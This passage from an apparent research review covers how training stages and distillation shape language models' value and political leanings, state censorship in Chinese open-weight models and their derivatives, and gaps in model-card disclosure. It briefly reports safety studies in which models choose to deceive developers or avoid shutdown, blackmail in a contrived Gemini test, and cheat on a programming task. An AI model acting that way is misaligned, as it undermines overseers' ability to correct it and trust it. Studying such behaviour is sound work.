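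Some of the early change may come from a model learning to answer questions at all, because a pretrained checkpoint has no settled way of doing so. When Liu and colleagues gave multiple-choice opinion questions to three pretrained checkpoints, the checkpoints picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, whatever it was, so the team did not treat the answers as preferences.

Preference optimisation changed stances much less than SFT did. Bhatia and colleagues continued training with UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which Murthy's team also used. They describe the resulting change in stances as minimal, which seems a little strong. On climate change, PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised it by 0.27. Both shifts are larger than the one Alpaca caused on immigration. But on abortion, no method moved any stance by more than 0.13.

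The reason appears to be that in most of these comparisons the preferred and rejected answers take the same position and differ only in tone, length or style, so a model can learn little from them about immigration. To test this, the researchers had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and labelled one side as preferred throughout. When DPO rewarded supportive answers, the probability of support on immigration rose by 0.53. When it rewarded opposition, which the model had rarely expressed before, the model moved only part of the way. PPO barely moved the model in either direction because it penalizes drift from the starting point, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

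### Removing an opinion with SFT, DPO and GRPO

Liu and colleagues studied how hard it is to remove a preference a model already has. They used American survey questions on which most Democrats give one answer and most Republicans another. They made eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B by SFT, on data that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers in steps of 10%. Then they gave each version a final round of training, again with every mixture, and looked for the mixture that restored balance, meaning that the model agreed equally often with each party's majority.

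A second round of SFT brought models to rough balance from every starting point, using a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO needed more opposing data when the initial leaning was stronger. A model trained only on Republican answers reached rough balance when 70% of the DPO comparisons favoured the Democratic answer, but it stayed Republican with an even split.

The mathematics of the two methods explains most of this. Suppose a question has two answers, and a share *p* of the training examples favours the first. SFT minimises

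$$-p\log \pi(y_1) - (1-p)\log \pi(y_2)$$

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*. The minimum lies where π(*y*₁) equals *p*. The starting model does not appear in the expression, so with enough training its opinion stops mattering.

DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from the start of the round. Let *d* be the change in the log-odds of the first answer over the second since then. DPO minimises

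$$-p\log \sigma(\lambda d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\lambda d)$$

where σ converts log-odds into a probability and λ sets how firmly the copy anchors the model. The minimum lies where σ(λ*d*) equals *p*. With evenly split data, *d* is zero and the model keeps whatever odds it began with. With λ at 0.1, the value that Liu's team used, a 60–40 split multiplies the odds by about 58 at the minimum. That is a large change, but a strong enough initial preference can absorb it. (The team also gave SFT a learning rate 40 times higher than DPO's, so the loss functions are not the whole explanation.)

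GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, eight in this experiment, and a scoring rule rates each one. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers are the same, they get the same score and the model learns nothing. When Liu's team took the model that had seen only Republican answers and used GRPO to reward only Democratic ones, the model still favoured the Republican side. It presumably almost never produced a Democratic answer for the method to reward.

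The table shows how many of the eleven starting points never reached balance with any final mixture, according to Liu and colleagues.

| Training sequence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, then DPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

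The three-stage sequences look worst partly because their middle stage used the same skewed mixture as the first, so two rounds of training had reinforced the preference before the last one pushed against it.

These results are weaker evidence about real opinions than Bhatia's free-text answers. The team implanted the preferences itself, in a narrow multiple-choice format. When it reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too, so the models had evidently learned, at least in part, to favour high or low option numbers. A balanced score can also hide strong views, since a model that sides firmly with Democrats on half the questions and with Republicans on the other half scores as perfectly balanced.

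The team also repeated the training on the instruction-tuned releases of the three models, which came with leanings of their own. After SFT, these models' scores differed from those of the pretrained versions by only 0.02 on average. Training directly on a question therefore seems to override the leanings instilled by an upstream developer, as well as those the researchers had implanted.

### Preferences that come back

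A model can stop expressing a preference in its answers and still be easy to train back to it. Liu and colleagues took models that favoured Democratic answers after three stages of training and fine-tuned them on 40 examples of Republican answers to other questions. This flipped 28% of the Democratic answers from models that had favoured that side since the first stage, and 83% from models that had favoured the Republican side until later training reversed them. After only two stages of training, the difference was much smaller, at 26% and 37%.

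The researchers also halved the weight changes from the second of two training stages. This flipped 59% of the answers in models that had switched from Republican to Democratic, and 1% in models that had been Democratic throughout. So two products can score the same on a political test and behave differently after the next update. A builder who has trained a skew out of a model should test for it again whenever the model gets further training, even on an unrelated subject.

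### Transfer through distillation

Liu and colleagues also tested whether distillation can pass on an opinion through examples that contain no opinions. They had pairs of Llama-3.1-8B teacher models that leaned in opposite directions each answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests: sentence puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics. They then trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo student models on the answers.

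The students picked up a little of their teachers' leanings. On the opinion questions the teachers had trained on, the two teachers differed by 62.8 percentage points on average. Students of opposite teachers differed by 5.6 points for OLMo, 3.6 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. The average gap went in the same direction for all three sets of questions, including the mathematics problems, whose solutions the teachers wrote out in full.

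At most about 9% of the gap between the teachers passed to the students. Repeating the team's main opinion training with new random seeds typically shifted scores by 1 to 8 points, so a 1.5-point gap from one student would mean little if the direction were not consistent. The teachers were also poor, because their only post-training had been on opinion questions, and distillation lowered Qwen's mathematics score from 68.9% to 29.6%. A company would use a better teacher and usually far more than 5,000 examples, and it is unclear whether that would strengthen or weaken the effect.

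Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that deleting training examples with an undesirable property often does surprisingly little to remove that property from the model. The post studies three such properties in Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

Opinions transfer from one model to another far more readily when the training examples contain them. WildChat is in effect a distillation dataset, since GPT-3.5 wrote its answers. Bhatia's team attributes the neutrality of models trained on it to GPT-3.5's cautious style. A builder who generates training examples with another company's model should expect to copy that model's stance on any contested subject the examples cover.

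### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that a base model's leanings persist when later training data does not address them and are overwritten when it does. This is an inference, because no study has compared how ordinary task data and data about a specific skew affect the same known skew from pretraining.

It fits the four studies fairly well. Flan and Tulu-2 teach language tasks and conversation, and presumably contain little that would correct anchoring or framing, so the base model's biases remained. WildChat and Alpaca contain positions on public questions, and the models adopted them. Standard preference data rarely sets one position against another, and it changed stances less. Murthy's case falls in between, because both preference datasets reward something related to honesty or kindness, and both shifted the models without erasing the difference between the models.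 Christian and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward models, where general preference data narrowed the gap between base models but did not reliably close it.

The training method also matters. SFT has no built-in constraint that keeps the model close to its starting point, while DPO does. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, can only reinforce answers the model already gives. Reinforcement learning alone would therefore be the least likely to change a leaning the model expresses almost every time.

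The studies also measured different stages of training. Bhatia and colleagues explicitly excluded pretraining, and the preferences that Liu's team tried to remove came from an earlier round of SFT. Such preferences may be easier to remove than ones from pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which uses synthetic documents to instil beliefs about values, cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust.

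Even when a model is trained directly on some questions, the opinion it learns spreads to related ones at perhaps a quarter to a half of its strength. Liu's Llama models ended an average of 36 points away from balance on party questions that their training covered, and 19 points away on those it did not. For questions that divide people by education, the figures were 37 and 9. Training that corrects an opinion probably spreads no better to related questions.

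### Changing only the pretraining text

The cleanest way to test whether values persist would be to train several models from scratch on different text and then give them identical post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text and one on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained with extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

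Each test question put the model in the position of an AI that could, for instance, deceive its developers or avoid shutdown, and offered one acceptable action and one harmful one. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing the discussion of AI from that text lowered the rate to 31%, and adding the documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. The researchers had written those documents around the same scenarios as the test questions, but the effect also held on 1,503 questions from other sources, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

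All the models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 comparisons. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on the good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Both post-training datasets contained many safety examples, but these mostly covered dangerous requests and toxic language rather than deception or the pursuit of power. A difference from pretraining therefore survived extensive post-training that mostly targeted other behaviour, as the inference predicts.

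The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI did worst before post-training, at 51%, but afterwards it did better than the model pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour can make it easier for later training to target. Pretraining had a lasting effect here too, but opposite to what its content would suggest. The questions also differ from the contested ones that define a value skew, since hardly anyone thinks an AI should deceive its developers.

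Developers could use the same method on purpose. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so an organisation could in principle apply the method to an existing pretrained checkpoint. In this experiment, though, the last stage used 50 billion tokens, and full post-training still had to follow. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) puts the assistant's intended character into the training text from the start, on the view that values installed early may last longer. Both methods mainly suit upstream developers, but builders may find that future base models come with deliberately chosen values that are harder to remove.

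### Evidence from larger models

All the models trained in these experiments had 11 billion parameters or fewer. The closest evidence from large models is Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. It compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had been through SFT, reinforcement learning and other stages, with versions that received only Gemini's usual SFT after pretraining. The two sets of models scored similarly on moral dilemmas for AI systems, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task.

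This supports Bhatia's finding that the stages after SFT change relatively little, at a scale closer to that of commercial products. It does not show whether pretraining or SFT was responsible, because every model compared had both. The measures concern safety more than contested values, and Google DeepMind warns against assuming the result holds for other model families.

### Tuning only on company tasks

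If the inference is right, a builder that trains an instruction-tuned base only on its own work, such as insurance claims or software tickets, will get a product that keeps most of the base's leanings on questions those tasks don't raise. Adding more claims and tickets would not remove those leanings. Liu and colleagues found that a trained-in political leaning persisted even when the training data held five times as many exam questions as opinion questions.

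Harvey's Tenet, for example, had training that consisted of legal assignments, so one would expect it to have kept nearly all of Kimi K3's leanings outside legal work and to have changed mainly where the checklists rewarded a particular judgement.

If a builder starts from a pretrained checkpoint instead, the builder's own SFT will set many of the product's stances. As the Alpaca result shows, the builder could give the product a position on immigration by choosing a general-purpose dataset for unrelated reasons.

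Company data can also contain more opinion than it appears to. Past replies to customers might always favor the firm in a dispute, or always recommend the cheaper treatment. The model would probably learn this pattern as a stance, and more firmly than the data warrants. In Liu's experiments, models that answered directly were more one-sided than their training mixture, though having them write out their reasoning first mostly prevented this.

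The prediction has at least one counterexample. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models trained only to like sports teams from either the American South or the coasts. Their answers to many political questions changed, but not towards either party. Both versions became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. The original model usually denied having opinions, so the paper suggests that the models may simply have learned to express them. Narrow training can therefore change how a model answers contested questions without anyone intending it, especially if the examples are all confident and one-sided.

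A builder who wants to change a particular leaning should write SFT examples about that subject, as some developers have done to remove political censorship from Chinese models. The examples should cover many different questions, because the effect spreads weakly, and any preference optimisation or reinforcement learning should come afterwards. Companies that do no post-training can still use the system prompt. Murthy's team found that telling commercial models to be informative or to be kind changed their answers in the expected direction, and changed them more than the same instruction changes people's answers.

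## State censorship in Chinese open-weight models and their derivatives

Political censorship in Chinese models is the most studied bias that developers have deliberately put into base models. It is useful for testing whether derivative models inherit such biases, because researchers know in advance which topics should trigger it and can check for the same behaviour in products built on those models.

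### What the Chinese rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China issued interim measures for generative AI services in 2023. Providers must "uphold core socialist values" and may not generate content that endangers national security, subverts state power or undermines national unity. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, describes how technical standards turn these phrases into a test. The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and replaced one from February 2024.

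Before a company launches a service to the public, it must submit 2,000 test questions. The model has to respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits, and it may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration.

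The cap on needless refusals probably restrains companies less than it seems to. The harmless test questions are not public, and CEIAS thinks companies most likely write their own. A model can therefore pass and still refuse innocent questions that come near a sensitive subject. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies also have a reason to refuse too much. An answer that breaks the rules can get a company into trouble, while a needless refusal does it little harm.

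CEIAS describes these rules as applying to services offered to the public. A developer could in principle comply by running filters on its own servers, while releasing weights that had no political training.

### Filters and weights

Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that restrictions trained into a model's weights go with every copy, and potentially into every product fine-tuned from one. A filter on a hosted model affects only the hosting company's service, so for a builder who downloads the model, only the behaviour in the weights matters.

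DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has censorship in its weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues found in *R1dacted* (2025) that the censorship persisted when they ran the model privately. They assembled about 10,030 questions that R1 censored. To find them, they started from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, collected questions on the same subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and dropped any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe.

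Dropping the unsafe questions was important. The team had first looked at an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, but many of them asked for something harmful, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the set. The set therefore mostly measured ordinary caution.

The team kept only questions that R1 censored, so the collection shows how R1 censors but not how often. R1 gave a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused outright in 2.7%. A builder who tested R1 by counting refusals would therefore have missed nearly all of the censorship. In both kinds of response, R1 skipped the reasoning that it normally writes before an answer.

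### CAISI's scores for DeepSeek and Kimi

The best-known measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025, CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as four American models. The test had 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. A model's score is the percentage of CCP talking points on each question that its answer agrees with, averaged across the questions.

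The ratio sounds more dramatic than the scores behind it. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports scores of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, and 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's score is therefore roughly twice theirs in English and at least four times theirs in Chinese.

In December 2025, CAISI published censorship scores for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an ancestor of the model that Harvey's Tenet is built on. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, close to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English and showed very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so Kimi's 26% can't be compared with V3.1's 12%. A score based on talking points may also understate censorship by omission.

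CAISI belongs to a rival government and has a stake in the result. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek findings with the words "American AI dominates". The score also depends directly on a US agency's view of what counts as misleading. These are good reasons to look for measurements from elsewhere, though they don't make the numbers wrong. CAISI's censorship figures are also becoming dated, since its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost but gives no censorship score.

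### Measurements from 2026

Academic studies from 2026 consistently find state censorship in Chinese open-weight models. According to CEIAS, a study in *PNAS Nexus* tested nine models on 145 politically sensitive questions and found that the Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the time, while the Western models refused at most 3% of the time. More recent work examines what triggers the censorship and how much it varies between Chinese developers.

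*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts. Its main benchmark uses claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked media, but two control experiments are more relevant here. One used 50 uncontroversial political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. The other used 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests.

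Ten of the nineteen models complied with China-critical requests less than ten points less often than with uncontroversial ones. The only Chinese model among them was Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which fell from 99% to 92%. The other three Chinese models fell much further: DeepSeek V4 Flash from 96% to 18%, Kimi K3 from 88% to 24%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 96% to 41%. Six American models also fell, by 12 to 18 points, perhaps because a claim like "Taiwan is a de facto independent nation" is more contentious than one about the Olympics.

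Kimi K3 shows why a builder should consider a provider's filter separately from a model's weights. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer, and the benchmark counts those as refusals. Even if K3 had complied with all 55, its compliance rate would have been about 52%, still far below 88%, so the visible filter cannot explain the whole drop. The rest could come from the weights or from some less visible instruction on Moonshot's side, and the study's data cannot show which. Harvey trained K3's weights on another company's platform, so it would have avoided the filter but not any censorship in the weights.

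The same result makes a safety score harder to interpret. On the main benchmark, K3 resisted state propaganda better than any model except Anthropic's. Quelle and colleagues say that political censorship explains part of the Chinese models' apparent resistance, since a model that avoids the subject of China also avoids writing propaganda about it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues isolated the trigger for refusals more cleanly by keeping a request the same and changing only the country. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse a political request set in China than the same request set in a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The gap also appeared among open-weight models. Refusals depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, and the models often refused to help even with peaceful pro-government rallies. This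 matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors removed calls for collective action more than they removed complaints.

A builder whose product never mentions China may still run into the skew. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities, on topics from cuisine to press freedom. Another model, Claude, scored how far material about China had displaced the country in question. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. The displacement was serious in almost 10% of the English answers, and most of those barely dealt with the country at all. The subject of the question triggered the displacement, regardless of the country's relations with China.

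The table gives the share of answers with serious insertions on the ten most affected topics, according to CEIAS.

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

GLM's clean record in InfoOps Bench, which used only English, may therefore not hold in Chinese. CEIAS tested hosted versions of the models through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. CEIAS also asked each question only once.

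Not every study finds more censorship in Chinese than in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan's status and found that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models did worse in English. DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko suggests deliberate targeting of foreign readers, but the data cannot support that. The Qwen and Kimi gaps are one question each, and even DeepSeek's gap of four would arise at least one time in eight if language made no difference.

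Answers also failed automatically if they contained phrases such as "province of China", so a model could fail just for reporting Beijing's position. Ko, who sits in Taiwan's parliament, did the scoring. The Chinese questions may have been written in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which may lead models to draw less on official text than the mainland's simplified characters would.

Censorship can also affect technical work, though the evidence is thinner. CEIAS cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Mentioning a sensitive subject, for instance by saying the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities by up to 50%. SmartBear's Nowlan expected political bias to have little effect on technical workflows. That is probably right for most code, but a customer's name or location can make a prompt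 politically sensitive.

### What a derivative inherits

Builders have already made many models from Chinese ones. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) calls the release of such derivatives a significant development. A builder can train a Chinese model's weights further, as Harvey did, or train a different model on a Chinese model's answers. Reports about "models based on DeepSeek" can easily obscure which method was used, and what the evidence shows largely depends on that.

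DeepSeek itself released several models distilled from R1. Naseh and colleagues examined these too and, according to Ko's summary, found that the censorship transfers to them. They also studied how much effort it takes to pass censorship on without harming a model's performance. If censorship transfers only when the training examples include censored answers, a builder who distils only mathematics or code should inherit much less of it.

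*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a July 2026 study from the AI company CTGT, tested whether OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B picked up the censorship of DeepSeek V4 Flash after learning financial reasoning from it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported the study for the news site Semafor as evidence that models created from Chinese ones do not always keep their censorship.

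The study used 152 pairs of questions, each matching a sensitive Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere. One paired the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine, and another paired a freeze on bank deposits in Henan with the Cyprus bail-in. Four models from different American companies rated every answer from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more censorship. Subtracting the score for the foreign subject from the score for the Chinese one separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss hard subjects. The team ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so no outside filter could affect the result.

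The table shows the average scores on the 76 pairs about core political subjects, according to Yu and colleagues.

| Model | China-related question | Matched question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected answers | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained with DeepSeek as teacher | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

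The DeepSeek-trained student did not become more censored. Over all 152 pairs, which include economic events such as the bank freeze, its gap was 2.58 points, slightly below the untouched model's 3.94, while the teacher's was 32.02. The two teacher figures together imply a gap of about 19 points on the economic questions alone, so DeepSeek's censorship extends to subjects a bank might ask about.

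Semafor's headline goes further than this evidence. The experiment tested whether the skew spreads to a student model, in this case an American one that began with no measurable censorship of China. It did not test whether fine-tuning removes existing censorship, so it doesn't settle what happens when a company fine-tunes DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own weights. Albergotti does note that the study covers a single pairing of models.

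The test was also easy to pass. According to *Show HN*, a forum post by CTGT's founder, cgorlla, the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. The method looked for the point where the student's reasoning went wrong and trained the student on a short corrected passage from there. cgorlla expected no transfer because earlier work had found hidden transfer through unrelated data between models that share a starting point. CTGT plans to repeat the test with a Chinese teacher and a student from a Chinese model family such as Qwen.

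CTGT's comparison could also have missed a weak effect. In the distillation experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, student models picked up 2% to 9% of the political gap between their teachers from unrelated questions. The same shares of DeepSeek's 45 points would be one to four points. CTGT's comparison would certainly miss a one-point effect and might miss a four-point one. An effect that small hardly matters to a bank that uses a Chinese teacher only for arithmetic and valuation. CTGT sells models to financial firms, but it has published the questions, code and data for others to check.

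The search company Perplexity tried to remove the censorship more directly. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, a version of R1 trained further to answer questions on censored subjects. Similar targeted training overwrote opinions in the experiments of Liu, Xu and colleagues, but it had much less effect on questions it did not cover. A convincing test of R1 1776 or any similar model would therefore cover subjects left out of its training, include questions in Chinese as well as English, and check for stock statements as well as refusals. Success on the Tiananmen question alone proves little, because any developer trying to remove Chinese censorship will train on it.

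### The leanings of Western models

A common reply is that every model carries its makers' leanings, and that Western evaluators notice only the foreign ones. Work by Buyl and colleagues, cited by Liu, Yu and colleagues, supports the first claim. It found that models from different geopolitical settings take different ideological positions, which is consistent with their creators having influenced them.

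Ko cites two other 2026 studies on the direction of the Western leaning. Chen and colleagues had models predict votes in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and compared the predictions with the real votes. The models leaned left or to the centre and were biased against right-wing conservative parties. Peng and colleagues tested 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East and found that most lean left or centre-left. This finding complicates the reply, because a leaning that most models share whatever their origin is hard to attribute to the politics of any one country's developers. It may come from shared training text or similar post-training.

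Western models can also absorb Chinese state influence from shared training text. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Amed and Knockel (2025) warn that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to side with the state. A study in *Nature* by Waight and colleagues, cited by Quelle and colleagues, found that across countries, models rated a government more favourably in its national language if the state controlled the media tightly. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Choosing an American base model therefore does not fully avoid this bias, especially for a product with Chinese-speaking users.

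The reply is less convincing as an argument that the two cases are equivalent. No Western model in the *PNAS Nexus* study refused more than 3% of the questions, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no gap on CTGT's political pairs. But both tests used subjects that are sensitive in China, so they were bound to favour Western models. A fair comparison would also need an equally careful list of subjects that American developers or their government would rather models didn't discuss. A left-of-centre leaning may also affect more users than censorship, because far more people ask about taxes or immigration than about Xinjiang.

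### Whether a named skew is easier to remove

A builder who knows that a model censors Tiananmen can write training examples about it and check the result against the historical record. Chinese censorship is an unusually clear target because the rules list broad categories, the censors leave a record of deleted articles, and matched questions can show whether any censorship remains. A builder has none of these aids when correcting a general tilt to the left or towards agency over communion. The builder would first have to discover the tilt and then decide what a balanced answer looks like, and its customers may disagree about that.

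This should make censorship easier to remove, but no study has trained both kinds of skew out of the same model and compared the effort. The parts of the censorship that are easy to name may also not be all of it. CEIAS's Australian example, for instance, would not appear on any list of forbidden Chinese topics. If a developer has kept facts out of the pretraining text altogether, removing the refusal won't supply them, but a builder could add them with new training data.

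Censorship also seems to be shifting from refusals to answers that promote the official account, which are harder to label as censorship. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. They asked about politically sensitive pictures and people in both languages and scored refusals separately from answers that promote the official account. Such an answer might describe the man who stood before the tanks in 1989 as part of a military parade. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of these answers, including in the two non-Chinese models.

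Over four generations, Alibaba's Qwen models refused less often and used official framing more often. The models also differed somewhat in size, and the newest had a different architecture, so the trend may not reflect a deliberate change. But a builder who compared these releases by counting refusals would have concluded that each upgrade made the censorship milder.

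## What model cards say about values and lineage

Newer Qwen releases refuse less and use official framing more, which a builder would want to know before choosing one. The obvious place to look is the model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, intended uses, test results and limits. Most cards describe a model's capabilities in more detail than its values. A company that builds a product on someone else's model might not name that model at all.

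### What a model card was for

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that people choosing between models could compare them on "ethical, inclusive, and fair considerations" as well as performance. *“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) lists the nine sections of their template, which cover the model itself, its purpose, its training data, its test data, the factors that might affect its performance, the measures the developers chose, the results, ethical considerations, and any warnings or advice. Developers would report results separately for different groups of people, so that a buyer could see whether a model worked worse for some of them.

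The paper's two examples were a model that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments. For both, a tester can label the right answers in advance and count the errors for each group. The format is therefore better suited to reporting unequal error rates than value skews, which have no right answers to test against. A developer could describe a political leaning under ethical considerations, but the template does not call for measuring it.

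The system card is one of three other kinds of document that overlap with the model card. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with a new model. It is usually longer than a model card and concentrates on safety tests, often of the model together with its safeguards. A builder who puts a different system prompt and different filters around the same model can't assume the results still hold.

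A datasheet describes a dataset, including how and why its makers collected and processed it. A datasheet for the pretraining text would show a builder which languages and sources a base model learned from.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and licences. Companies keep similar lists for ordinary software so that they can find every product containing a faulty component. An AIBOM could help them find every product built on a base model with a known skew, but someone would have to measure the skew separately.

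### Cards on Hugging Face

Most open-weight models are available through Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform where each model's page can carry a card. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 of these models, all with more than 100 downloads. The tool found a licence for 73% of the models, a training dataset for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. Only 211 had a description that was more than a placeholder.

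The average completeness score of 54 out of 100 makes the documentation look better than it is. Every AIBOM in the study got 20 points for basic fields, such as a serial number, and no model scored below 46.6. On the part of the score that covers the model card, the average was 19.5%.

Some of the gaps, though, are probably there because the tool missed information in the cards. It found no statement of intended use and no ethical considerations for any of the 97,940 models, but studies that examined the cards themselves found plenty of similar material. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that about 60% described uses the model was not suitable for. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined the cards of 18 popular models and found that 12 covered intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, although the 18 cards were about twice as long as is typical even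 for popular models. The tool may have missed some limitations and safety assessments too, so the 17% and 10% are best treated as minimums.

*When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 159,000 models, which found that training datasets were disclosed for 14% of them and any information about bias for 18%. Erfan and colleagues put the figure for datasets at 39%, but the rise is not good evidence of progress, because they left out models that hardly anyone downloads.

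Cards are much better on technical matters. In the *AI Transparency Atlas* sample, more than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. All but one of the 18 popular cards included sample code. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that documentation serves development better than it serves the people who later reuse a model. A link to a research paper is a useful sign for a builder. Erfan and colleagues found technical limitations documented for 49% of models with both a paper and a declared dataset, compared with 7% of models with neither.

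None of these figures measures how many cards report a model's political or moral leanings. The 11 categories in *AI Transparency Atlas* include bias and fairness but not leanings on contested questions. A general warning that a model may reflect biases in its training data would presumably count as information about bias, even though a builder couldn't learn from it which way the model leans. The share of cards that report a direction is therefore probably well below 18%.

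### Four open-weight models compared

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of what developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. For companies that did not submit a report, the team searched websites, model cards, research papers and code repositories, so an item that earned no point is unlikely to be in the model card.

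The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The drop partly reflects a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only 9 were unchanged. Properties of the training data scored lowest, at 15%.

The table shows how many indicators the developers of four open-weight models met in the areas most relevant to values and lineage. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Wan and colleagues report.

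| Area (number of indicators) | Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 (Meta) | Granite 3.3 (IBM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer obtained its data (12) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Size and make-up of the data (5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic facts about the model, including its lineage (4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Risks considered and tested (5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Measures to reduce risks (5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
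| Intended behaviour (4) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

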